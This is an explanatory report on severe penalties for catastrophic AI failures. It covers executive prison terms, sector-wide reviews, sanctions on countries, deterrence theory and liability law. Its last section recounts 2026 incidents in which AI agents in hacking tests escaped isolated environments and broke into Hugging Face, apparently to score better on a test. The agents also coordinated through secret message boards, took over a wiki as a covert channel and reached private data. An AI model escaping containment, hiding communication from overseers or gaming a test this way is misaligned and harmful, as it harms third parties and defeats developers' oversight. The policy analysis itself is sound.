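# The most severe penalties for catastrophic AI safety failures: criminal liability for executives, sector-wide safety review and sanctions on jurisdictions

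## The three penalties and the failures they are meant for

American state laws on AI safety passed so far mostly rely on mild measures, such as a duty to report incidents and a fine for failing to do so. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed much harsher penalties for the worst cases. The three most severe are prison for company leaders, a safety review of the whole industry after an accident at one company, and economic sanctions on countries that host dangerous development. All three concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by their computing power, spending or revenue.

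### The enforcement ladder

Regulators often arrange their penalties in order of severity. The best-known account of this approach is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. In their account, a regulator starts with persuasion, moves to warnings and fines if a company won't cooperate, and keeps prosecution and the loss of a licence in reserve. The threat of these last penalties gives companies a reason to cooperate early.

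The lowest step for frontier AI is a duty to report. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Reporting is meant to let officials learn what went wrong while there is still time to act on it. The next step is fines, which are meant to punish the company and deter failures.

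The next penalty above fines is the stop order, a government order to suspend, slow or shut down an AI system or its development. Its purpose is prevention, so it can make sense even against a company that has done nothing wrong, for instance when a model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed remedies in roughly this order in a June policy framework, with fines first, then a ban on deploying further models until the company fixes its violations, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Support for such powers has gone up and down. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, found that newer state bills had dropped the shutdown provision of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By December, Congress had three serious bills that would let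 the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Reporting duties, fines and stop orders all fall on the company concerned. The harsher penalties reach other people.

Executive liability is the criminal punishment of a company's leaders as individuals. A company can treat a fine as a business cost and pay it with shareholders' money, but executives must serve their own prison sentences. The penalty is meant to punish executives after a failure, and the hope is that fear of prison will also change their decisions years before one could happen.

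After an incident at one developer, a sector-wide safety review examines all comparable developers and may also pause their work. Its main purpose is to learn from the incident, because if one company's containment failed, rivals that use similar methods may have the same weakness. The review is a penalty for those rivals only in its effects, since they lose time and money without having broken any rule.

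Sanctions on jurisdictions are trade, financial or technology restrictions that governments impose on a country because of what it does or permits. They are meant to prevent harm by getting that country's government to stop or police AI development there. Much of the hardship they cause falls on people who have no say over that development.

These purposes can work against each other. Learning depends on candid reports, and an executive who could go to prison because of a report has a reason to keep it vague. A badly designed severe penalty could therefore weaken the basic reporting duties.

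### What counts as a catastrophic failure

Penalties this severe need a clear definition of the event that would justify them. A catastrophic failure is an AI-caused event whose harm exceeds a threshold that a law sets in deaths, injuries or money. SB 53 sets one such threshold, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, sets another. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a third in Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October.

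| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 3444 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since September 2025 | Introduced February 2026, not passed | Leaked October 2026, under revision |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Kind of event | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | Creation or use of such a weapon; conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it | A bioweapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control |
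| What the threshold decides | Which risks developers must plan for and report on | Which harms a liability shield would cover | When the government could ask a court to block a model |

The money figure is nearly the same across these measures, but the number of people differs, so an accident that killed 70 would count in California but fall short of the figure in SB 3444. The lower number is becoming more common. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, and CSIS found that New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a Massachusetts bill all followed California in setting it at 50. SB 3444's last listed action on the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) was a return to the Assignments committee in May 2026.

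The thresholds are similar, but the texts use them differently, as the bottom row shows. SB 53 and Anthropic's draft apply them to harm that might happen, while SB 3444 applies them to harm that has already happened. Neither SB 53 nor SB 3444 sets a prison term for meeting the threshold, so anyone using these definitions in criminal law would be taking them from texts written for another purpose.

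SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident and excludes a fall in a company's share price. A model that stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year might stay below the threshold, unless a court treated the thefts as one event. SB 3444 has no single-incident wording. CSIS notes that the European Union's list of serious incidents starts much lower, with the death of one person, and includes violations of fundamental rights. A threshold that low suits a duty to report but would be a poor trigger for halting an entire industry, which is a reason to keep a high threshold for the harshest penalties.

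A high threshold leaves out near misses, incidents that could have become catastrophic failures but caused limited harm. A developer whose model escapes and does nothing may have been just as careless as one whose model escapes and kills 60 people. SB 53 doesn't even require developers to report many near misses. Loss of control over a model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

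### Waiting for harm or punishing the broken rule

A legislature can penalize causing harm or breaking a safety rule. SB 53's fines are for breaking rules. A large developer that fails to report an incident or follow its own safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody is hurt.

Suppose two developers each skip a required test of whether a new model can help make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody misuses the first model, but a customer uses the second to make a virus that kills thousands. A penalty triggered by harm falls only on the second company, and only after the deaths. A penalty triggered by breaking the rule can fall on both companies before either model is released. The timing matters because nobody can recall a virus. Waiting might be tolerable if the worst outcome were a billion-dollar computer outage, since the company could repair the damage and compensate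 the victims.

Compensation has limits even when the harm is less final than that. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where US law caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They observe that the cap gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the risk of harm. They conclude that discussion of liability has to begin when the risks become visible, before any harm occurs.

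That is a strong argument for rules, but rules have to anticipate the right danger, and a company could pass every required test and still cause a disaster that no test covered. Many people will also think prison is excessive for a skipped test that caused no harm. Traffic law addresses the same problem by punishing both the violation and the harm. Drunk driving is a crime even without a crash, and the sentence is much longer if the driver kills someone. A stop order can come between the two, as in Anthropic's draft, which would require a foreseeable and imminent risk but no actual harm.

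### Proving fault

Prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant had a particular state of mind, which is called the fault requirement. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, has four levels of fault. Suppose a chief executive approves the release of a model that later helps someone make a pathogen. The executive acted with intention if they aimed to cause deaths, and with knowledge if they knew that deaths were practically certain. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for example by reading alarming test results and releasing the model anyway. Negligence means failing to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen, perhaps because the executive never asked for the tests. Strict liability requires no proof of fault.

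The leaders of AI companies don't want a catastrophe, so intention and knowledge will rarely apply, and the real choice is among the lower levels of fault. SB 3444 sets the threshold at recklessness, so a negligent developer that had published the required safety documents would keep the bill's protection. But because recklessness depends on what the executive knew, a company that tests carefully creates much more evidence for the prosecution than one that never tests. Courts reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but a negligence standard would reduce it further.

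Negligence is judged against a standard of care, and frontier AI has few settled standards. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts consider whether a practice was reasonable, even if it was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by sending a boat out without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but a radio cost very little compared with the lost cargo. By that reasoning, an AI company couldn't excuse skipping a test by showing that its rivals skipped it too. The tugboat case was civil, however, and criminal negligence generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

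Strict liability is the easiest standard to prove, but prison sentences based on it are the hardest to defend. US law comes close to it in the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets courts convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain regulatory offences, even if the officer neither took part in them nor knew of them.

The burden of proof is a second hurdle for prosecutors, who must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant in the United States normally needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence falls between the two. SB 53's whistleblower rules use both lower standards. An employee must show by a preponderance that raising a concern contributed to the retaliation, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

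The difference between civil and criminal standards of proof could decide a catastrophe case, because the causes of AI harm are hard to trace. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that an attack would have failed without a model's help, a civil court can hold the developer responsible, but a criminal court should acquit. A government can usually get a stop order through civil or administrative proceedings, with weaker evidence than a conviction requires. Sanctions on a country require no trial, and the governments that impose them rely on their own assessment.

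### Conduct abroad

A country's criminal law applies mainly within its own territory. Many countries also claim authority over their citizens' crimes abroad and over foreign conduct that causes harm at home, though US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Even when a law applies worldwide, prosecutors need to bring the defendant to court. Extradition usually requires a treaty and an act that both countries treat as a crime, and some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. An executive in a country with no AI offence may therefore be out of reach even when the evidence is clear. Sanctions on jurisdictions are meant to address this problem by putting pressure on the government that shelters the developer.

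### Legitimacy and enforceability

Each of these penalties has to be legitimate and enforceable. A penalty is legitimate if it is lawful, proportionate and fairly imposed by a body entitled to impose it. It is enforceable if the authorities can detect, prove and punish a violation in practice.

Much of the argument over legitimacy concerns who writes the rules. SB 53 makes large developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. A modest fine for breaking such a framework seems fair, but a prison term would be perverse, since the leaders of the company with the strictest framework would face the greatest risk of prison. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Anthropic's framework discusses at length the opposite worry, that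 officials might abuse their power. Its suggested safeguards include requiring an agency to go to court to obtain a remedy, letting it act only on a fixed list of violations, and making it hold equally capable models to the same standards. Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies and has an obvious interest in such limits, but most people would want these protections before the state imposed a severe penalty on anyone.

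To enforce a penalty, authorities must first learn of the failure. Frontier developers can use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, and Kierans and colleagues warn that outside regulators can't see them there. Authorities must then identify the person responsible, which is difficult in a large company where many people share each decision. Anthropic proposes that every safety framework name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. It suggests this alongside civil penalties and doesn't mention prison, but naming an officer would also help prosecutors.

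The two tests often conflict. Strict liability makes convictions easier and harder to justify, while a requirement to prove intention does the reverse.

No government has yet jailed an executive, reviewed the whole industry or sanctioned a country over an AI catastrophe, so the evidence on all three penalties is indirect. Deterrence theory predicts how companies should respond to extreme penalties, if its assumptions about companies hold. The AI incidents of 2026 tested existing law, but they were near misses. Draft laws and treaties show which penalties their drafters want, which may have little to do with what would work. In other dangerous industries, authorities have prosecuted executives and shut down whole fleets or plants, but those industries' technologies are older and better understood. Studies that measure deterrence provide the firmest numbers, but they mostly cover violations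 common enough to count, and catastrophes are too rare for that.

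## What deterrence theory says about extreme penalties

Deterrence theory treats breaking the law as a decision about costs and benefits. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In the simplest version of the model, a company obeys a rule when

*p* × *f* > *g*

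The probability of punishment, *p*, is the chance that a violation is discovered and ends in conviction. The penalty, *f*, is everything the offender would lose, converted into money. For a prison sentence, this includes lost earnings and the value the person puts on freedom. The gain from violating the rule is *g*, which for an AI company might be what it saves by skipping a test plus the head start it gets on rivals. Multiplying *p* by *f* gives the expected penalty. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, which has an expected penalty of $100.

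Extreme penalties appeal to governments partly because investigators and courts are expensive, while a bigger fine costs little more to collect. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, so a government can catch half as many offenders, double the fine, and keep the expected penalty the same. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. This would suit frontier AI, where regulators see little of what happens inside the companies, but it works only if the penalty can keep rising.

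### A safeguard the company won't pay for

A developer might have to decide whether to spend $300 million on a safeguard, such as stronger containment for a new model. If skipping it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, more than three times the cost of the safeguard. A developer that had to bear all of the harm would therefore pay for the safeguard.

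The company won't bear all of it. If it is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most $100 billion, whatever a court orders. Even if conviction is certain after an accident, the company's expected loss is 1 in 1,000 times $100 billion, or $100 million. The safeguard costs $300 million, so the company skips it. If the chance of conviction is only half, the expected loss falls to $50 million. Raising the fine from $1 trillion to $5 trillion makes no difference, because the company couldn't pay even the smaller fine.

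Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that it leads companies to take too little care and leaves victims without full compensation. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which no single company could repay.

The problem has become smaller because some AI companies are now so valuable. In May 2026 Anthropic had reportedly agreed to raise money at a $900 billion valuation, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. The table shows how a company worth that much would decide in the same example.

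| Company's worth | Chance of conviction after an accident | Expected loss | Pays for the $300 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| $100 billion | 50% | $50 million | No |
| $900 billion | 100% | $900 million | Yes |
| $900 billion | 50% | $450 million | Yes |
| $900 billion | 25% | $225 million | No |

No improvement in the courts would be enough to deter the smaller company, but the larger one would be deterred if prosecutors or victims could prove their case more than a third of the time.

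The larger company's figures are probably too optimistic. Its valuation reflects hopes about future profits, and a disaster might destroy those hopes before any trial. Shareholders would still suffer the loss, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but a fine would add little to that loss. The accident could also do much more damage. If it did $16 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $16 billion, but the company still wouldn't spend more than $900 million to prevent it.

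The 1 in 1,000 chance no longer matters when the law punishes the missing safeguard itself. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a fine above $3 billion makes the safeguard worth buying, and a company worth $100 billion can pay that. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which would be far too small even if inspectors caught every one.

### What a prison term adds

Executives can still be imprisoned after a bankruptcy. Becker noted that a sentence of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside, which would apply to most technology executives.

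Prison is also a wasteful punishment. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, whereas a prison sentence spends money on guards and buildings and takes the prisoner away from useful work. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) therefore concludes that a government should use fines as far as is feasible before considering prison. The paper's model is about individuals, but the same reasoning makes prison easiest to justify when a company has run out of money, which is most likely after a catastrophe.

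How much the threat of prison changes the decision depends on what the executive stands to gain. Suppose a chief executive owns 2% of the $100 billion company, and skipping the safeguard would make those shares worth $6 million more. Skipping it also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would wipe out the executive's $2 billion of shares and lead to certain conviction and prison. To outweigh the $6 million gain, the total personal loss from an accident would have to exceed $6 billion, so the executive would have to dread prison as much as losing another $4 billion. If an accident led to conviction only half the time, prison would have to seem as bad as losing $8 billion, for a total loss of $10 billion, and few people value anything that highly.

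A prison sentence for skipping the safeguard is far more frightening than one imposed only after a catastrophe. If the chance of conviction is one in ten, the sentence only has to seem worse than losing $60 million. The threat of prison after a catastrophe could still sway a head of safety who lives on a salary and gains almost nothing from the money saved by skipping the safeguard. But the head of safety may not make the final decision, and the people who do tend to own the most shares.

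This reasoning holds only if courts survive the accident. If AI kills everyone, or disrupts society so badly that the legal system stops working, the chance of punishment is zero and the length of the sentence is irrelevant. Executives would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a person who fears only for their own life will take far less care than one who considers all eight billion. A penalty can affect this kind of risk only if it is imposed for something that happens earlier, such as a broken rule or a near miss.

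### Civil remedies for the gap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making companies pay for near misses through tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue over injuries. Ordinary damages compensate victims for harm they have suffered. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he suggests adding punitive damages for the much greater harm the company risked. These would cover dangers nobody can sue over afterwards, including extinction and accidents too large to insure. Weil believes insurance policies now cover at most around $10 billion.

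Weil gives the example of a system that carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the lesser disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, punitive damages would be about $81 billion, with $80 billion of that due to the chance of extinction. If the jury instead put that chance at 1 in 100 million, the total would drop to $1.8 billion. Weil would spread the sum across the lesser failures that victims can sue over, putting more of it on those where the same precautions would also have reduced the extreme risk.

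Weil accepts that experts would give juries very different estimates, but argues that juries needn't be accurate in each case as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is plausible for car accidents, which produce thousands of cases, but less plausible for AI near misses, since there may be only a few before a catastrophe, or none. A company may also be unable to pay an $81 billion award. Current US law is another obstacle, since punitive damages require malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages.

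The proposal has a large advantage over rules because officials don't need to know which safeguards work; the company has to find out for itself. Weil wants developers to consider waiting six months for better tools if they see even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

If a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, Friedman would have all the other developers cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. He bases this on the guaranty funds that US states use for insurance, in which surviving insurers cover the claims of one that goes bankrupt.

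In the worked example, the careless company's own expected loss stays at $100 million, so this doesn't directly change its incentive to buy the safeguard. But its rivals would owe the other $900 billion if a court found the careless company liable. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, that gives them an expected loss of up to $900 million from one missing safeguard, so they would be better off even if they paid for the safeguard themselves. Friedman hopes they would instead agree on common safety practices, share safety tools and submit to outside audits, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this cooperation.

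The rivals could do this only if they knew the safeguard was missing, and AI companies guard their secrets closely. They would also be paying for an accident they hadn't caused, which is hard to defend unless they had some real power to prevent it. Friedman considers the worry that a company will take more risks if others share the bill. He mainly answers that the company should have to spend everything it has first. He then allows that it might be better to rescue a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough. That exception would be dangerous, because any developer in trouble could claim to be close to one.

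Shared liability has little effect if courts rarely find the first company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would address that weakness by imposing strict civil liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage count cumulatively over 12 months, so a series of smaller failures could qualify.

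Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. The institute, an advocacy group, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that proving carelessness as well is close to impossible when the evidence sits inside the developer's own labs. Several other provisions would make it harder to escape responsibility:

- A developer couldn't argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own.
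- Victims could collect the full damages from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model.
- A company that released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes from their use for five years.
- Contracts that pass the bill to smaller businesses would be void.

Of the figures in the table, the bill raises the chance that a court holds the company liable but not the company's worth. That could make the safeguard worth buying for the $900 billion company with a 25% chance of conviction, but not for the $100 billion company, because the bill doesn't require insurance or create a shared fund. The bill also treats anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over its models as a developer. A founder who runs the company might therefore be personally liable, although the wording leaves room for argument.

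### The case for safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Its supporters have a reasonable economic argument. A developer collects only part of the benefit when its model helps doctors or scientists, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back models that would do more good than damage. Juries also judge decisions after seeing how badly they turned out. A company that knows the conditions beforehand can plan to meet them, and may test more openly if the results are less likely to make it liable.

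Illinois bill SB 3444 shows how much protection from liability can depend on its conditions. To keep the protection, a developer would have to avoid recklessness and follow its published safety protocol. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer could skip the safety documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify through the European Union's safety rules or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill doesn't specify whether the protection covers criminal as well as civil liability.

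OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) said the approach reduced the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also warned against a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). In the same article, law professor Anat Lior said the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring recklessness set a very low bar. Weil, also a law professor, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

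In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer reported that the company said it had been silent on that provision and that some people had mistaken this for approval. This explanation is strange, because OpenAI had testified for the bill, whose central provision was the safe harbor, and the sponsor had described the bill as OpenAI's initiative. OpenAI instead joined Anthropic in backing SB 315, which the governor signed in July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). SB 315 has a milder safe harbor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a way to comply through substantially equivalent requirements, which saves developers from doing the same work twice.

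Some people would rather have private bodies check that companies deserve protection from liability. California state senator Jerry McNerney has proposed voluntary panels to test AI programs, according to an article on the State Senate's *In The News* page. In the same article, policy analyst Dean Ball suggests that the industry could unite behind a federal standard shielding developers from most liability. If passing a panel's review earned companies that protection, they would have a reason to volunteer, but they might also shop for the most lenient reviewer.

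Voluntary safe harbours are also limited, because a company will spend no more to qualify than the liability it expects to avoid. The $100 billion company expects to lose at most $100 million by skipping the safeguard, so it would turn down a safe harbour that required the $300 million safeguard. The companies with the least to lose, which liability already fails to deter, would accept only cheap conditions.

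### How severe penalties can backfire

In practice, raising the penalty can lower the probability of punishment, though the discussion so far has treated the two as separate.

A harsher penalty can weaken deterrence, for instance by encouraging concealment. Suppose courts convict half of guilty executives and sentence them to five years, so the expected sentence is two and a half years. The legislature then doubles the sentence to ten years. Frightened staff stop writing down their doubts, and the chance of conviction falls to one in five. The expected sentence is now two years, so the harsher law deters less.

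Lower penalties for confessing can encourage companies to report their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, include self-reporting among the standard extensions of the theory. A company that faces a $500 million fine and a one in five chance of discovery has an expected penalty of $100 million, so it will report itself only if the fine for doing so is less than $100 million. Discounts are harder to offer on prison sentences, because the public may not accept a light sentence after many deaths.

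Heavy penalties can also remove marginal deterrence, the economists' term for an offender's reason to avoid doing something worse. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so may as well steal $5,000. Similarly, if an AI developer's escaped model has already killed 60 people, and the developer's leaders face ruin and the maximum sentence whatever they do next, they have little to lose by hiding the escape and trying to recover the model quietly, even if the delay could kill thousands more people. A sensible law would reserve a much heavier sentence for concealment and reduce the sentence for leaders who raised the alarm at once.

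The judgment-proof problem weakens marginal deterrence even when the law is well written. If $200 billion of damage would bankrupt a company, $10 trillion would cost it no more.

Extreme penalties could also make executives too cautious. An executive who could go to prison over a model, but gets no matching reward for the patients it might save, may delay it long after further testing has stopped being useful. These penalties are meant to encourage caution, and Weil would welcome more of it. The problem is worst when courts punish careful companies by mistake. Suppose that after an accident, courts convict the leaders of careless companies 50% of the time and the leaders of careful ones 30% of the time. Taking care then reduces the chance of conviction by only 20 percentage points. More generally, Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the benefit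 of obeying the law.

Finally, Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. A jury might well hesitate to imprison one executive for 20 years over a decision that dozens of colleagues shared. If executives expect such hesitation, the 20-year sentence could deter them less than a two-year sentence that juries would impose.

### When a threat of sanctions is credible

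The same inequality applies to countries. A country that hosts dangerous development will stop if the probability of sanctions times the losses they would cause exceeds what it gains by continuing. But sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, through lost exports and retaliation. Once the threat has failed to stop the development, the country that made it may prefer to back down. A host country that expects this will ignore the threat.

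Suppose a host country expects to gain $50 billion from AI development. Sanctions would cost it $80 billion, so it will stop only if it thinks the probability of sanctions is above 62.5%. Imposing them would cost the sanctioning country $30 billion. That country believes sanctions have a one in five chance of stopping a project that would otherwise do it $100 billion of expected harm, so they are worth $20 billion to it. It would lose $10 billion by carrying out its threat, so the threat isn't credible. If it also expected to gain $15 billion from showing other countries that it carries out its threats, the total benefit would be $35 billion, which exceeds the cost and makes the threat credible.

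A government can make its threat more credible in several ways. It can pass a law that triggers sanctions automatically, so that backing down requires a public vote. It can choose restrictions that hurt the target much more than its own country, such as withholding a component that few other countries make. It can also act with allies to spread the cost, though each ally will be tempted to leave the expensive part to the others.

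The host country must also believe that compliance will spare it. If it suspects that a rival wants to hold back its AI industry in any case, it has no reason to expect relief from stopping development, and the threat loses its effect. Convicting innocent people weakens deterrence for the same reason, because obeying the law is no longer a reliable way to avoid punishment. Some governments may also regard leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, and trade restrictions are unlikely to harm them more than they think stopping would.

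### Assumed probabilities and calculating leaders

The 1 in 1,000 chance in the worked example is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is only $10 million, and the company is right to skip a $300 million safeguard. At 1 in 100, the company's own expected loss is $1 billion if conviction is certain, so it buys the safeguard without any special penalty. The judgment-proof problem changes the decision only when the added risk is between about 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000, and nobody can measure the risk from one missing safeguard that precisely.

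Estimates for AI as a whole differ widely too. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton now puts it above 50%. If a legislature bases penalties on the highest of these figures and companies act on the lowest, the penalties will deter much less than the legislature intended.

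The model also applies only if leaders respond to odds. Becker argued that this doesn't require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, which is fair for burglary or tax evasion, since offenders can see how often other people get caught. AI executives have no such record to judge by, because none has seen another go to prison for a catastrophe. In Becker's model, people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher penalty, and the reverse is true of people who dislike it. Founders of AI companies have often taken large risks with their money and careers, which suggests that a higher chance of conviction would deter them more than a harsher penalty, but only studies of real companies can test that.

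An executive's beliefs about rivals may matter even more than their attitude to risk. Friedman quotes Elon Musk explaining why he stopped holding back on robots and superintelligence: "it's happening whether I do it or not." An executive who believes someone else will cause the catastrophe anyway thinks their own restraint would prevent almost nothing. They may also doubt that prosecutors would trace the disaster to their company, in which case even a life sentence adds little to the expected penalty.

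## How existing law coped with the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were built on OpenAI's models. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, but a person who did the same would almost certainly have faced criminal charges. The attack was the first serious test of whether existing law could punish a developer for what its models do.

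### The break-in and the disclosures that followed

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters it uses in public products, and the test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. The AI risk research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing what happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact through a secret message board and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

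The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI didn't notice it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

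The intruders accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' models or data. The incident was a near miss, with damage far below the thresholds for a catastrophic failure.

Other companies then found similar incidents. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three previously unnoticed intrusions, and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that had left its test environments open to the internet. OpenAI later admitted to more cases. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists a German wiki that agents took over and used as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and a break-in at a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

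These disclosures suggest that the chance of getting caught is low. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because it searched its records after another company's scandal. A developer that never reviewed its records would have found nothing to disclose.

### Why hacking law needs a human hacker

The most obvious law to use against OpenAI was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must show that the unauthorized access was intentional and be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made it unauthorized. If OpenAI's account is true, nobody at the company knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face until the attack was over.

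Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Recklessness would describe OpenAI's conduct better than intention, but the part of the Act that punishes people who recklessly damage a computer applies only if they broke into it on purpose.

Many people find this result absurd. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that any of the long reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

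Some lawyers think the companies can no longer claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its models might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, the developer knows what its agents can do, so the next attack is at least a knowing one.

Kajunju's argument is weaker when a developer can predict break-ins only statistically. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year and one in 1,000 ends with an agent breaking into someone else's computer. The developer can be practically certain that some break-ins will happen that year, but it doesn't know which tests will cause them. Criminal law rarely treats such statistical knowledge as guilt. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but prosecutors don't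 charge it with knowingly killing anyone. The argument would be much stronger against a company that reran the same test, with the same model, in an environment it knew an agent could get out of. Even then, prosecutors would need to persuade a court that expecting a break-in amounts to intending one.

Prosecutors could also try to prove deliberate ignorance. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states pointed to press reports of earlier warnings, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. That difference could decide a criminal case, because an executive who saw the signs and chose not to investigate might be treated as if they had known, while one who missed them would be negligent at most.

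### Companies answer for employees, and an agent isn't one

Under US law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit, such as by bribing a customer to win a contract. England's narrower rule requires a senior manager to have committed the crime. Slabe, a former lawyer who researches AI liability, points out that both rules require a human with a guilty mind, which an AI agent can't supply.

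Prosecutors would struggle to build a case on what OpenAI's staff did. The staff decided to run a hacking test on the company's own systems with the filters off, which isn't a crime, while the agents carried out the acts that would be criminal.

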